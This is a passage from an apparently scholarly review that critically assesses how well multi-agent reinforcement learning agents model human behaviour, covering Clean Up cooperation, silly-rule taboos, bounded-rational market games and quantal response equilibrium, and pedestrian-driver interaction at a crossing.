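Anonymity weakened cooperation but did not eliminate it. Anonymous groups cleaned 85 per cent as much as identifiable ones and earned 80 per cent as much. Their 982 points were also well above the 550 or so that five non-cleaners would collect between them. Hughes and colleagues' statement that "anonymity destroys human cooperation in this setting" is therefore too strong, and a model in which anonymity eliminated cooperation would fit human behaviour less well than one in which it reduced cooperation.

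### Did people really take turns?

A group can share the cleaning by taking turns or by giving each player a stretch of river. The reward doesn't specify either arrangement, so how agents divide the work looks like a good test of the model. Hughes and colleagues report that both people and agents took turns rather than relying on territories.

The turn-taking score is based on the order in which players entered the river. Each entry counts for more the longer ago that player last had a turn. A score of 0 means that one player took every turn, and a score of 1 means that four other turns passed before anyone went again. If every player were equally likely to make each entry, the expected score would be 0.59. People scored close to this, with 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous. The chance score is lower if some players enter more often than others, so the human groups may still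 have rotated a little. The identifiable agents scored 0.75 and were the only ones that clearly took turns.

The stronger human result is that groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more (p = 0.001). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through another variable, attributes about 29 per cent of people's gain from identifiability to turn-taking, compared with 47 per cent for the agents. Since nobody made groups take turns, the analysis can't rule out that good organisation led some groups both to take turns and to earn more.

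The drop in territoriality is also hard to interpret. The measure is 0 when all players use the same parts of the river and 1 when their parts don't overlap. When a group spends longer in the river, its players' parts probably overlap more, whatever their plan.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing the river into territories. When a cleaner walks back to the orchard, the others can see that apples will soon run short unless someone takes over. To learn to divide the river, five beginners moving at random would have to stay in separate places long enough to notice the benefit. This explanation is sensible, but the reputation reward may also contribute. Because credit for past cleaning fades within a few dozen steps, the agent that has gone longest without cleaning is usually furthest below the average and has the strongest incentive to clean next.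 Changing how fast the credit fades would show how much of the turn-taking comes from the reward.

### What the comparison can support

McKee and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their model "accurately predicts" the spatial and temporal patterns of group behaviour. In the 2025 version, they say instead that the model shows the same difference between conditions as people do, and that they built it after finding the effect in people. The later description is better, because they didn't estimate w₁ and w₂ from human choices or use the agents to predict what people would do in an unseen task. Hertz and colleagues cite Clean Up as a closed loop, but McKee and colleagues completed only the training and comparison steps.

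The anonymity result also follows partly from the model's design. The reputation reward depends on information about cleaning, and the researchers corrupted that information in the anonymous condition, so it would have been surprising if the agents had cleaned just as much.

The two versions of the game differ in their rules as well as their length. Agents react faster than people, so the researchers changed the rules for the human players to produce a similar dilemma. When 30 per cent of the river is polluted, apples grow at the full rate in the human game but at only about 6 per cent of the full rate in the agents' game. The researchers confirmed that both versions are social dilemmas, but the differences are so large that only the direction of an effect can be compared with any confidence. Fitting w₁ and w₂ to the human data would require training agents under the human rules.

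It is also unclear which part of identifiability affected people. The identifiable screen showed both who each player was and how much everyone had cleaned. Someone who doesn't care about reputation but is willing to clean as long as others do would want to know how much the others had cleaned. Identifiability also let players fine the right person, and a fine took 40 points from its target. The questionnaire gives some support to the reputation explanation, since people reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8). An experiment that showed the players' colours and the cleaning bars in separate conditions would distinguish these explanations.

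Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other models might reproduce the same facts and that reputation may not be what drives people in this game.

### Other motives that clean the river

Several other intrinsic rewards also make agents cooperate in Clean Up. One is inequity aversion, which economists developed to explain why people turn down unfair offers. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give the version used for learning agents:

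−(w₁/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (w₂/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0).

N is the number of players and e is a running total of a player's recent earnings. The sums run over the other players, so the agent loses reward for each player who is ahead of it or behind it. In Clean Up, agents clean mainly because they dislike being ahead. An agent with many more apples than the others can reduce this penalty by leaving the orchard to clean the river.

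Another is social value orientation, a term from psychology for how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a set of fast simulated environments, express it as an angle:

U = r − w · |θ_target − θ|, with θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

A target of 0° is selfish, 90° is fully altruistic and 45° is an even split. If an agent earns 6 while the others average 2, θ is about 18°. An agent with a target of 45° is then penalised for the 27° gap, which it can narrow by cleaning so that the others find more apples.

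These motives are difficult to tell apart in ordinary play. A player who stays in the orchard while others clean is behind on cleaning and ahead on apples, so concern for reputation and dislike of being ahead both push that player towards the river at the same moments. Data from Clean Up alone could fit either motive, or a mixture.

The anonymous game was meant to tell these agents apart. Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity shouldn't matter to agents with inequity aversion or social value orientation, because these motives depend on how much the others earn and not on who they are. They make a similar argument about agents that clean when others clean. But these are only expectations, as they don't report training the rival agents in the anonymous game. For the agents that clean when others clean, they also overlook that the anonymous screen hid how much the other players cleaned.

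### The same training can end in different places

As in Barfuss and colleagues' simulation, agents with the same motives can settle into different behaviour in Clean Up. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a two-player version of the game. They repeated the training ten times for each type of reward, changing only the random starting point, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per round.

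| What the agents want | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average of both players' apples | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Own apples, with inequity aversion | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Both players' apples, divided fairly | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Selfish pairs always ended with one agent cleaning and the other eating most of the apples, which fits the Chicken-like payoffs in the human data. With inequity aversion or the combined reward, either one or both agents cleaned, depending on chance in training. In a harder version, where cleaning failed half the time, both inequity-averse agents cleaned in two runs, only one did in seven runs, and neither did in one run.

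A modeller who correctly ran the simulation with the combined reward only once could find that this motive leads to shared work or that it leads to exploitation. The prediction therefore has to be a distribution over outcomes. To test it, the modeller has to compare how often each pattern appears in many training runs with how often it appears in many human groups.

Hughes and colleagues' agent data are weak here because they come from only one trained population per condition, which supplied all 24 test groups. The agents had trained together in constantly changing groups, so the test groups shared a history, unlike the 24 human groups. The very large statistics for the agents (F = 1,090.7 for cleaning) show that the two trained populations behaved differently, but not how often a newly trained population would do the same.

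A group's total score doesn't show how its members divided the work and the earnings. In Mohamed and colleagues' five-player version, agents that valued the others' average earnings collected 1,530 apples between them, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. A group of another type of agent collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each of the five did about a fifth of the work. Comparing these agents with people would therefore require looking at individual players as well as the group's score.

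### Seventy days of practice

Hughes and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million steps, which is about 70 days of nonstop play at the speed of the human game. People had the tutorials and 14 two-minute rounds, and the rounds totalled 28,000 steps. Human groups showed no significant improvement between the first and last rounds of either condition, but with 12 groups in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

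So the people probably came to the game with most of what they needed, including some idea of what it means to do one's share, whereas the agents started with none of it. A model of this kind is therefore of little use for understanding how a human group behaves in its first few minutes.

This also matters for the explanation of turn-taking, which depends on what beginners find by chance. Hughes and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that people miss territorial solutions because video games have taught them to explore the whole map. If so, people and agents reach the same pattern for different reasons, and changing the game could make their behaviour differ. On a map that people already expect to divide up, such as one with five fenced plots along the river, they might choose territories at once, while untrained agents would still have to discover them.

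Guo and colleagues report that training in their environments, which include a version of Clean Up, runs at least 50 times faster than in an earlier standard collection. This makes fitting w₁ and w₂ to human behaviour, which requires many training runs, look much more practical than it did in 2021.

### New rewards, but no new human data

Mohamed and colleagues (2026) propose a social reward for these games that addresses a weakness in earlier ones. Inequity aversion and social value orientation both require an agent to observe other agents' rewards, but people can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. In the new method, an agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that to estimate what it would have received in the other agent's position. This is closer to how people might judge one another's situation, and it supports cooperation in Clean Up.

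However, Mohamed and colleagues compare their agents only with other agents, as Wei and colleagues did. Both groups also chose the strength of the social motives by searching for settings that performed well. Wei and colleagues searched for the weights before their main runs, and Mohamed and colleagues selected theirs for high group earnings or for a measure that also rewards equality. This is reasonable for engineers who want agents to cooperate, but it can be the wrong target for a model of people, because human groups in Clean Up earned much less than they could have. The agents that earn the most may be further from human behaviour than mediocre ones.

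### Silly rules: a hypothesis that started with agents

Simulation can also be useful before human data exist, by suggesting things nobody had thought to look for. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used agents to study why societies have so many rules with no obvious purpose, such as taboos on harmless foods. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) called these "silly rules", but stressed that they aren't silly to the people who follow them.

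Eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison acts only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of later berries to 1 point. By then an agent has eaten many other things and can't easily work out which berry caused the drop. Agents can also punish each other, which takes 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target.

The researchers compared three sets of rules, training 15 separate populations under each of the two that included a taboo:

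- With no rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, anyone who ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and punishing such an agent brought a net gain of 15 points. The agents learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry, because punishment came much sooner than the poison did.
- With a second taboo, on a harmless berry, agents learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly.

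The harmless taboo helped because punishing is a general skill. Chasing and hitting an offender works the same way whichever rule was broken, so more rules give agents more practice. Agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, and they learn sooner when punishment is quick and reliable. Köster and colleagues checked this by taking single agents out of training and placing them in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the harmless taboo were quicker to punish an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

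The benefit to the group was temporary. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more only in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and the difference in the sixth doesn't survive a correction for ten comparisons. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2021 draft, suggests the continuing burden of enforcing a useless rule as a possible reason, and says such burdens weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. The designers supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so the simulation doesn't explain where silly rules come from.

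For people, the hypothesis is that a group with an extra pointless rule will get better at enforcing rules in general and so follow its important rules sooner. No direct experimental test of this in people appears to have been published, but the closest studies address parts of it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies whether people who watch others punish some violations learn a general rule about punishment and apply it to new violations, which is close to the claim that enforcement carries over between rules. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 participants, using a framework that includes respect for rules as a motive in its own right. Köster and colleagues' agents have no such motive and obey only because disobeying lowers their reward. *Reading the Room* (2026)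 uses silly rules to test whether language models, rather than people, can learn unfamiliar norms.

There is good reason to doubt that the effect would appear in an ordinary laboratory. The agents benefit from the silly rule because they start out not knowing how to punish, whereas adults have practised scolding, gossiping and complaining all their lives. If people can already enforce rules well, an extra taboo would be a burden with no benefit. The hypothesis therefore predicts a benefit mainly where enforcement is hard to learn, perhaps among young children, or among adults using an unfamiliar and awkward way of sanctioning each other. A test could give every group the same delayed poison, give some groups one taboo and others two, and vary how difficult it is to punish. If the second taboo helped only when punishing was difficult, that would be fairly strong evidence for the proposed mechanism.

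## Laboratory markets with traders of unequal reasoning skill

Researchers chose the Clean Up agents' motives by hand, but Evans and Ganesh (2024) fitted their agents to human data in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The two JP Morgan researchers trained groups of agents to play simple economic games and adjusted how well the agents reason until their choices resembled those of students who had played the same games. Each agent maximises its payoff in the game minus a penalty for departing from a default habit.

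### The cost of leaving a habit

The habit, q, gives the probability of each action when the agent does no thinking. The agent's policy π can differ from the habit, but at a cost of λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

D(π‖q) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)).

The divergence is zero when the agent follows its habit, and it grows as the agent concentrates on actions that are unlikely under that habit. For example, if the habit gives 100 actions equal probability, the penalty is about 2.3λ when the agent chooses evenly among ten of them and about 4.6λ when it always takes the same one.

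In a game with a single decision, the agent picks the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ_a π(a)U(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of action a. At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that U(a) − λ log(π(a)/q(a)) must have the same value for every action. Solving for π(a), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives the choice rule:

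π(a) = q(a)e^{U(a)/λ} / Σ_b q(b)e^{U(b)/λ}.

An agent with λ near zero almost always takes the best action, and one with a very large λ just follows its habit. If the habit is uniform, q cancels out and leaves the softmax rule from the helping example, with β = 1/λ.

In a game with several players, U(a) also depends on what the others do. If all players have a uniform habit and the same λ, and each responds to the others' actual choice probabilities, the result is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players respond to what the others actually do, as in a Nash equilibrium, but their responses are noisy. The self-consistent 97 per cent rate in the two-person helping game was a QRE.

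The trained agents follow this rule only approximately. Each time an agent takes action a, Evans and Ganesh subtract λπ(a) log(π(a)/q(a)) from its reward. Because the agent takes that action with probability π(a), the average penalty weights log(π(a)/q(a)) by π(a)², whereas the KL divergence weights it by π(a). A λ fitted this way therefore isn't simply the inverse of a β from another study.

### Training with imperfect opponents

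Evans and Ganesh use rock-paper-scissors to explain why the simpler method of training perfect players and adding random errors afterwards doesn't work. Two perfect players each choose every move a third of the time. If one of them always plays scissors instead, the other should always play rock, but an agent trained only against perfect opponents would never have learned to do so. Even if the opponent plays scissors only half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, always playing rock gains a quarter of a point per round on average (counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1), while the perfect player's even mixture gains nothing.

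The agents therefore need their limits during training, so that each can adapt to the others' mistakes. Evans and Ganesh draw each agent's λ from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing negative values with zero, so they don't have to fit 100 separate values of λ. A single network acts for all the agents, which avoids the computation needed to train 100 networks. It receives the acting agent's λ, identity, habit and observations as inputs, so it can play skilfully for one agent and almost at random for another. Kwon and colleagues used a similar method to cover the possible settings of one person rather than a population.

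Fitting the model means finding two numbers, the mean cost μ and the spread σ. Evans and Ganesh tried seven values of μ, from 0 to 10, with six values of σ/μ, from 0 to 1, and kept the combination that came closest to the human data. The model does not estimate any particular participant's skill.

### Ordering, producing and forecasting

The first test is a supply chain with one supplier and two retailers. The data come from an experiment reported in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012). Thirty students played 30 rounds in random pairs. Each retailer can sell 50 units, but the supplier has only 90, which it divides in proportion to the retailers' requests. A retailer loses 5 for each unit it is short and 2 for each unit it can't sell.

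These rules reward exaggeration. If the other retailer asks for 70, the best reply is to ask for 87 or 88, which brings in about 50 units. Each retailer does best by asking for a quarter more than the other, up to the maximum of 100, so in the Nash equilibrium both ask for 100 and get 45. People most often asked for between 60 and 80.

The second test is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. A firm that produces x units earns x(2.4 − 0.04 × total output), where x can be any whole number from 8 to 32. The two-firm games had 64 participants and the three-firm games had 66. The equilibrium quantities, 20 with two firms and 15 with three, were the most common choices, but they made up at most a fifth of decisions.

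In the third test, the cobweb market, 36 participants forecast the price of a good. Higher forecasts lead to more supply, which lowers the price. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that misses by more than about 2.2 earns nothing. If everyone forecasts the price at which supply meets demand, the actual price varies only because of random shocks. In the experiment, the average price was often close to the price at which supply meets demand, but prices fluctuated much more than random shocks alone would cause.

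Evans and Ganesh tested the fitted agents with five rounds of two-fold cross-validation. In each round, they split the data in half a different way, chose μ and σ using one half, measured the error on the other, then swapped the halves. This gives ten tests per game. The table shows root mean squared errors, roughly the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The standard MARL agents used the same learning algorithm and network settings but had no penalty for leaving a habit.

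| | Perfect rationality | Standard MARL | Agents with fitted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Cournot, two firms | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cournot, three firms | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb prices | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The fitted agents had the lowest error in every game, and in the cobweb market they also reproduced the large price fluctuations.

### What the low errors leave open

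The two baselines in the table are weak. The Nash prediction for the Cournot game puts all its weight on a single quantity, so it has a large error whenever people's choices vary, even if they vary around the right number. The table has no figure for random guessing, but it can be roughly estimated. There are 25 possible quantities, and averaging the squared gaps over all 25 gives about the Nash error of 0.16. By the same arithmetic, agents that chose every quantity equally often would have an error of about 0.04, close to the fitted agents' 0.04 and 0.03. Most of the improvement in these games therefore seems to come from predicting that choices vary at all, though the fitted agents' choices also peak at the right quantity. The supply-chain result is more impressive, because requests bunched between 60 and 80, which random guessing would not predict.

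A fitted QRE would have been a more demanding comparison. Chen and colleagues had already fitted one to the supply-chain data, and report that it explained the data better than several alternative theories. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, had also extended QRE to players of unequal skill. It lets players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs, and in one variant players underestimate how strongly the others respond. Evans and Ganesh discuss how their model relates to these equilibria but don't compare its accuracy with theirs. Their results support bounded rationality over perfect rationality, but don't show that learning agents predict better than an older, simpler model. The agents' main advantage would be in games too complicated to solve for an equilibrium, and none of the three tests uses such a game.

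The held-out data also came from the same games as the fitting data. With only two numbers fitted to many decisions, overfitting was unlikely, so it isn't surprising that the agents did well on the held-out half. If Evans and Ganesh split the data by decision and not by person, both halves included choices by the same people.

Evans and Ganesh also took the payoffs from the rules of each game and fitted only the limits, so every failure to maximise money counts as weak reasoning in the model. This is a problem in the two-firm Cournot game, where many people chose 15. Evans and Ganesh see no particular reason for this except that people like round numbers. But 15 is also the cooperative choice. If both firms produce 15, their joint profit is at its highest and each earns 18, compared with 16 at the equilibrium. The three-firm game has a similar peak at 20, the quantity at which three equal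 firms drive the price to zero. Someone who cares more about beating rivals than about profit might choose it. Since 15 and 20 are also round numbers, the data can't separate these explanations.

The spread σ is also hard to interpret. Allowing some spread always improved the fit, which Evans and Ganesh take as evidence that people differ in skill. But Chen and colleagues found that retailers became more rational with practice, and a group of identical people who improved over 30 rounds would also produce a mixture of careless and careful choices.

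Participants' earnings could provide a better test. Under the choice rule above, an agent with a lower λ always earns at least as much on average as one with a higher λ against the same opponents, because it chooses the better options more often. *Cognitive hierarchy in capacity allocation games* presents a rival model of the same kind of supply chain, in which retailers differ in how well they reason about one another and in how capable they think the others are. This model predicts that profits first rise with reasoning skill and then fall.

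### A theory that can fit anything

QRE has a second formulation, in which each player adds a random error to the payoff of every option and picks the option with the highest total. The softmax rule follows if the errors are independent draws from one particular distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, if the distribution of errors is unrestricted, QRE can reproduce any pattern of choices in any one game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across options, or if they must have the same distribution for every option but can be correlated.

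Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example in which one person chooses between two options, worth 1 and 2. Suppose the better option has no error, and the worse one has an error of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The errors on the worse option average zero, yet 90 per cent of the time it appears to be worth 3 and the person picks it. Changing the 0.9 probability, and adjusting the negative error to keep the average at zero, can produce any other split between the two options.

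It follows that a good fit to one game is uninformative, however many times people play it, unless the modeller restricted the errors beforehand.

Replying to an earlier draft of this argument, Goeree and colleagues accept the mathematics but propose a narrower theory, regular QRE, with four conditions. Every option has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, raising an option's payoff makes it more likely to be chosen, and a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one. These conditions don't specify a distribution of errors, but they can rule out many patterns of play. In one game, Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns 9 if they choose Up and Left, and every other payoff is 1 or −1. Regular QRE requires Row to choose Up at least half the time and Column to choose Left between a sixth and a half of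 the time. Only 16.7 per cent of the possible pairs of choice probabilities meet both requirements.

Regular QRE also predicts that Row will choose Up more often if the 9 increases, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change in Row's behaviour. Laboratory results agree with regular QRE on this.

Haile and colleagues accept that such conditions make the theory testable, and that the softmax version can be very restrictive in games with more than two options. They think the most promising tests hold the distribution of errors fixed across games with different payoffs. Researchers had often avoided such tests by estimating a new precision for each version of a game. Haile and colleagues also cite studies in which a single distribution of errors predicted poorly across games, and in which the best-fitting distribution changed with the size of the payoffs or with players' experience. These findings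 are a problem for the loop, which needs λ to carry over to a new task.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) ran a test of this kind in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*. They used a series of games that differed only in their payoffs, and checked whether people's choices shifted towards options whose expected payoffs had risen. The test did not assume a particular distribution of errors. The pooled data clearly contradicted QRE, but the data for more than half of the individual participants were consistent with it. People may differ too much for one common rule, which would support Evans and Ganesh's decision to let skill vary. But each individual test used fewer choices, so it was less likely to detect a violation.

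Evans and Ganesh's main model has uniform habits, so the proof that QRE can fit anything doesn't apply to it. The Cournot data contradict the model in one respect. In the two-firm game, producing 16 earns more than producing 15 unless the rival produces more than 29 on average. A model with uniform habits therefore predicts more choices of 16 than of 15, whatever the values of μ and σ, but the human choices peak at 15.

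After seeing these peaks, Evans and Ganesh tried a habit that favours 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the model then reproduced every peak. They state that they added the habit afterwards, and they left this version out of the table of errors. They were right to leave it out, because a freely chosen habit makes the model as flexible as unrestricted QRE. For any observed frequencies p(a) above zero, a modeller can set q(a) proportional to p(a)e^{−U(a)/λ}, and the choice rule then returns exactly p(a). The habit would be informative if researchers first measured it in another task, for example by recording how often people pick round numbers when the choice has no consequences.

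### Paying for attention

Evans and Ganesh built on an earlier model with a different penalty. In rational inattention, a theory from the economist Christopher Sims, using information lowers a person's payoff. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) applied this theory to a simulated manager who sets employees' wages. The manager's reward is its usual payoff minus λ times the mutual information between what it observes and what it does. Mutual information measures how much the actions depend on the observations, and it is zero if the manager does the same thing whatever it sees.

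The manager can also have separate costs for different kinds of information, such as how much employees produce and how hard they work. In the simulations, a manager that gave little attention to output paid employees of different ability more equally. A manager that gave little attention to effort led employees to work harder for almost no extra pay. Mu and colleagues had no experimental data for these situations, so they could only examine what inattention would imply.

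Calculating mutual information requires knowing how often the manager takes each action overall, which depends on the policy it is learning. Mu and colleagues estimate the mutual information by training a second network to tell real pairs of observations and actions from shuffled ones. Evans and Ganesh avoid this step because the modeller supplies the habit in advance.

The two costs can lead to different predictions. A retailer that always asks for 100 units ignores all information, so its attention cost is zero. If the supply-chain game is the same in every round, rational inattention allows even a very limited retailer to play the Nash equilibrium. With a KL cost and a uniform habit, the same behaviour has the maximum cost, 4.6λ. The KL model fits the human requests much better, but it is odd to describe someone who makes the same request every time as thinking especially hard. The KL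 cost measures distance from the habit, and whether that corresponds to mental effort depends on whether people really have that habit.

### Later versions

Later work by the same team points out that the KL cost also ignores how close two actions are. If someone habitually contributes 20 tokens to a shared fund, the KL cost of always contributing 21 is infinite, and so is the cost of always contributing 40. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, propose a cost based on how far probability has to move along the scale, which is 1 for the first change and 20 for the second. They illustrate it with records of people who decided how many of their 40 tokens to contribute in each of 20 rounds. Most changes in people's expected contributions were smaller than 5 tokens. This may be partly because the method infers each person's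 policy from the average of all their past contributions, and after ten rounds one new choice can move that average by at most 4 tokens. They haven't yet trained agents with the new cost.

Fitting has also become more automatic. In ADAGE, Evans and colleagues add an outer learner that adjusts the agents' hidden parameters and receives a higher reward as the simulation gets closer to target data, such as market prices. This could replace searching a fixed grid of values for μ and σ.

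Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a shared network in a larger economy, training it to act for 20 households that can differ in how productive their work and savings are. In simple cases, the households reproduce the known solutions of standard economic models. This is good evidence that the learning works, but not that real households behave this way, because those models assume rational households.

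*Emergence from Emergence* (2025) fits population-level settings for traders' preferences to detailed records from a real financial market, and tunes the main rival models to the same records. This makes the comparison fairer than in Evans and Ganesh, where the rival models had no fitted limits. But market records are harder to interpret than laboratory data, because no experimenter set the traders' payoffs.

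There is also a case for such models in macroeconomics. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2024) argues that it is implausible for households to forecast interest rates by forecasting the distribution of income and wealth across the whole economy, as many macroeconomic models assume. Moll wants a replacement that is practical to compute, agrees with the evidence and has some protection from the Lucas critique, and considers reinforcement learning a promising candidate. For Evans and Ganesh's agents, that protection depends on μ and σ staying the same when the rules change. Evans and Ganesh fitted the two-firm and three-firm Cournot games separately, but as a first test they could use the μ and σ fitted to the two-firm game to predict the three-firm game.

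## Pedestrians and drivers with limited sight and movement

Evans and Ganesh's traders made mistakes because a habit was hard to leave, and nobody had measured the habit. On a road, some limits are physical, and researchers can study them separately. People judge distant objects poorly by sight and can't change walking speed instantly. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, gave limits like these to a simulated pedestrian and driver who learn together at a zebra crossing. The researchers assume computational rationality, as in the menu-search study, but here the pedestrian and driver adapt to each other.

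### What the pedestrian sees

People can judge how far away something on the ground is from how far below the horizon it appears. A small error in that angle matters little at close range and a lot at long range. Wang and colleagues give each agent an angular error with standard deviation ν, which makes its uncertainty about the other's position

σ = d_l × (1 − h/(d × tan(arctan(h/d) + ν))).

Here d is the distance between the two agents, d_l is the other agent's distance from the crossing point, and h is the observer's eye height (1.6 metres for the pedestrian and 1.2 for the driver). When ν is 0.01 radians (about half a degree), the uncertainty in a car's position for a pedestrian at the crossing is 0.6 metres when the car is 10 metres away, 2.2 metres at 20 and 8 metres at 40.

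The pedestrian also chooses where to look, with no penalty for looking around. Sight is sharpest at the centre of gaze, so the model multiplies the noise by a factor based on how densely the retina's output cells are packed at each angle. This makes the noise about 8 times larger for a car 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, and 24 times larger at 30 degrees. For the driver, the noise depends only on distance.

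Each agent combines its noisy glimpses using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from a series of imperfect measurements. The filter also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, so an agent can learn to hold back when it is unsure.

### Movement and rewards

The pedestrian can change speed only at the start of a step. Changing speed and walking fast both take effort, which the model subtracts from the pedestrian's reward. The driver chooses a target acceleration, but at each time step the car closes only a fraction 1/w of the gap between its current acceleration and the target. When w is 5, the car makes about half the intended change in acceleration after three steps.

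Wang and colleagues set the rewards by hand, with t as the time taken:

| | Pedestrian | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Getting across, or past the crossing | 40 − 0.5t | 40 − 0.5t |
| Collision | −40 | −40 |
| Progress towards the far side | + distance gained | – |
| Being on the road outside the crossing | −0.2 per time step | – |
| Effort of walking | −(effort × personal weight) | – |
| Not giving way to a pedestrian at the crossing | – | −30 |

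Before discounting, a driver who waits four seconds loses 2 points, and one who drives through in front of a pedestrian loses 30. These rewards favour giving way, so it is unsurprising that simulated drivers learn to do it. How and when they brake is a better test of the limits.

The effort weight reflects both a pedestrian's physical limits and their motives. Someone with stiff legs and someone in no hurry would both walk slowly, and because the cost of time is fixed at 0.5, the model can explain either only with a high effort weight. Wang and colleagues also tried fitting quantities such as the cost of time, but training took much longer and became less stable.

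### Eight numbers from 34 crossings

The human data come from recordings of one crossing in Leeds, which contain 311 pedestrians walking in the chosen direction and 49,167 vehicles in the nearest lane. Thirty-four interactions between a pedestrian and a vehicle remained after excluding cases where other people or vehicles might have interfered, or where the pair overlapped for less than six seconds.

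Each person appears only once in the data, so the researchers couldn't estimate individual limits. Instead, they assumed that four limits each follow a normal distribution across the population: the visual noise of pedestrians, the visual noise of drivers, the effort weight, and the sluggishness of the car. They fitted the mean and standard deviation of each. As in Kwon and colleagues' firefly study, a single round of training covered the whole range of settings. Each agent received its own limits and the mean and spread of the other side's limits. The researchers then searched 500 combinations for the one whose simulated speeds, positions and distances best matched the recorded ones.

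They compared the full version with versions lacking one or both kinds of limit, and with a behavioural clone. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| | Clone | No limits | Sight only | Movement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit (negative log-likelihood) | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.19 | 2.42 |
| Average position error (metres) | 5.92 | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.61 | 2.87 |
| Final position error (metres) | 11.54 | 11.79 | 11.36 | 9.41 | 5.41 |

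Sight limits alone reduce the misfit by 0.29 and movement limits alone by 0.38, but together they reduce it by 1.15. The simulations suggest this is because pedestrians with free movement rush across and always go first, so they hardly need to know where the car is. Pedestrians learn to look towards the car only when walking fast is penalised, which makes the car's timing matter. Drivers with perfect sight brake early and hard for these slower pedestrians, while drivers with noisy sight brake more gradually, as people do. Nobody programmed the looking behaviour, though the researchers didn't compare it with recorded gaze.

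The full version is weaker at predicting who goes first. In recorded cases where the car went first, the simulated pedestrian usually crossed first. The movement-only version also fitted the projected time gap between car and pedestrian at the crossing point slightly better (a misfit of 2.24 against 2.48). This is a serious weakness in a model of interaction, because the driver and pedestrian have to settle who crosses first.

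The misfit score is also biased. It measures how typical the simulated behaviour is of the recorded behaviour, so a model in which everyone does the most common thing can score well. This would tend to make the fitted variation between people too small. The researchers also report a statistic that compares whole distributions, and the full version did best on it for all four main measures.

They didn't test the agents at another crossing, and they fitted and tested them on the same 34 interactions. As a check, they also fitted each version to two-thirds of the two-second segments and tested it on the rest, but segments from the same interaction could be in both sets. They report only that the ranking stayed the same. Beating the clone is also a modest achievement with so few examples.

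One informal experiment came closer to testing a change in the environment. The real crossing is raised and works as a speed bump, so the researchers added a bump to the simulation. The simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped before it. People usually slow down for bumps because they dislike the jolt, but the simulated driver's reward doesn't include comfort. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a later model that also gives the pedestrian uncertain estimates of how vehicles are moving and lets it run or step back, which would allow it to correct a misjudgement halfway across.

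### Estimating precision from recorded traffic

In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) summarise all of a driver's limits in a single precision parameter, β. They assume that drivers are in a quantal response equilibrium and choose by the softmax rule.

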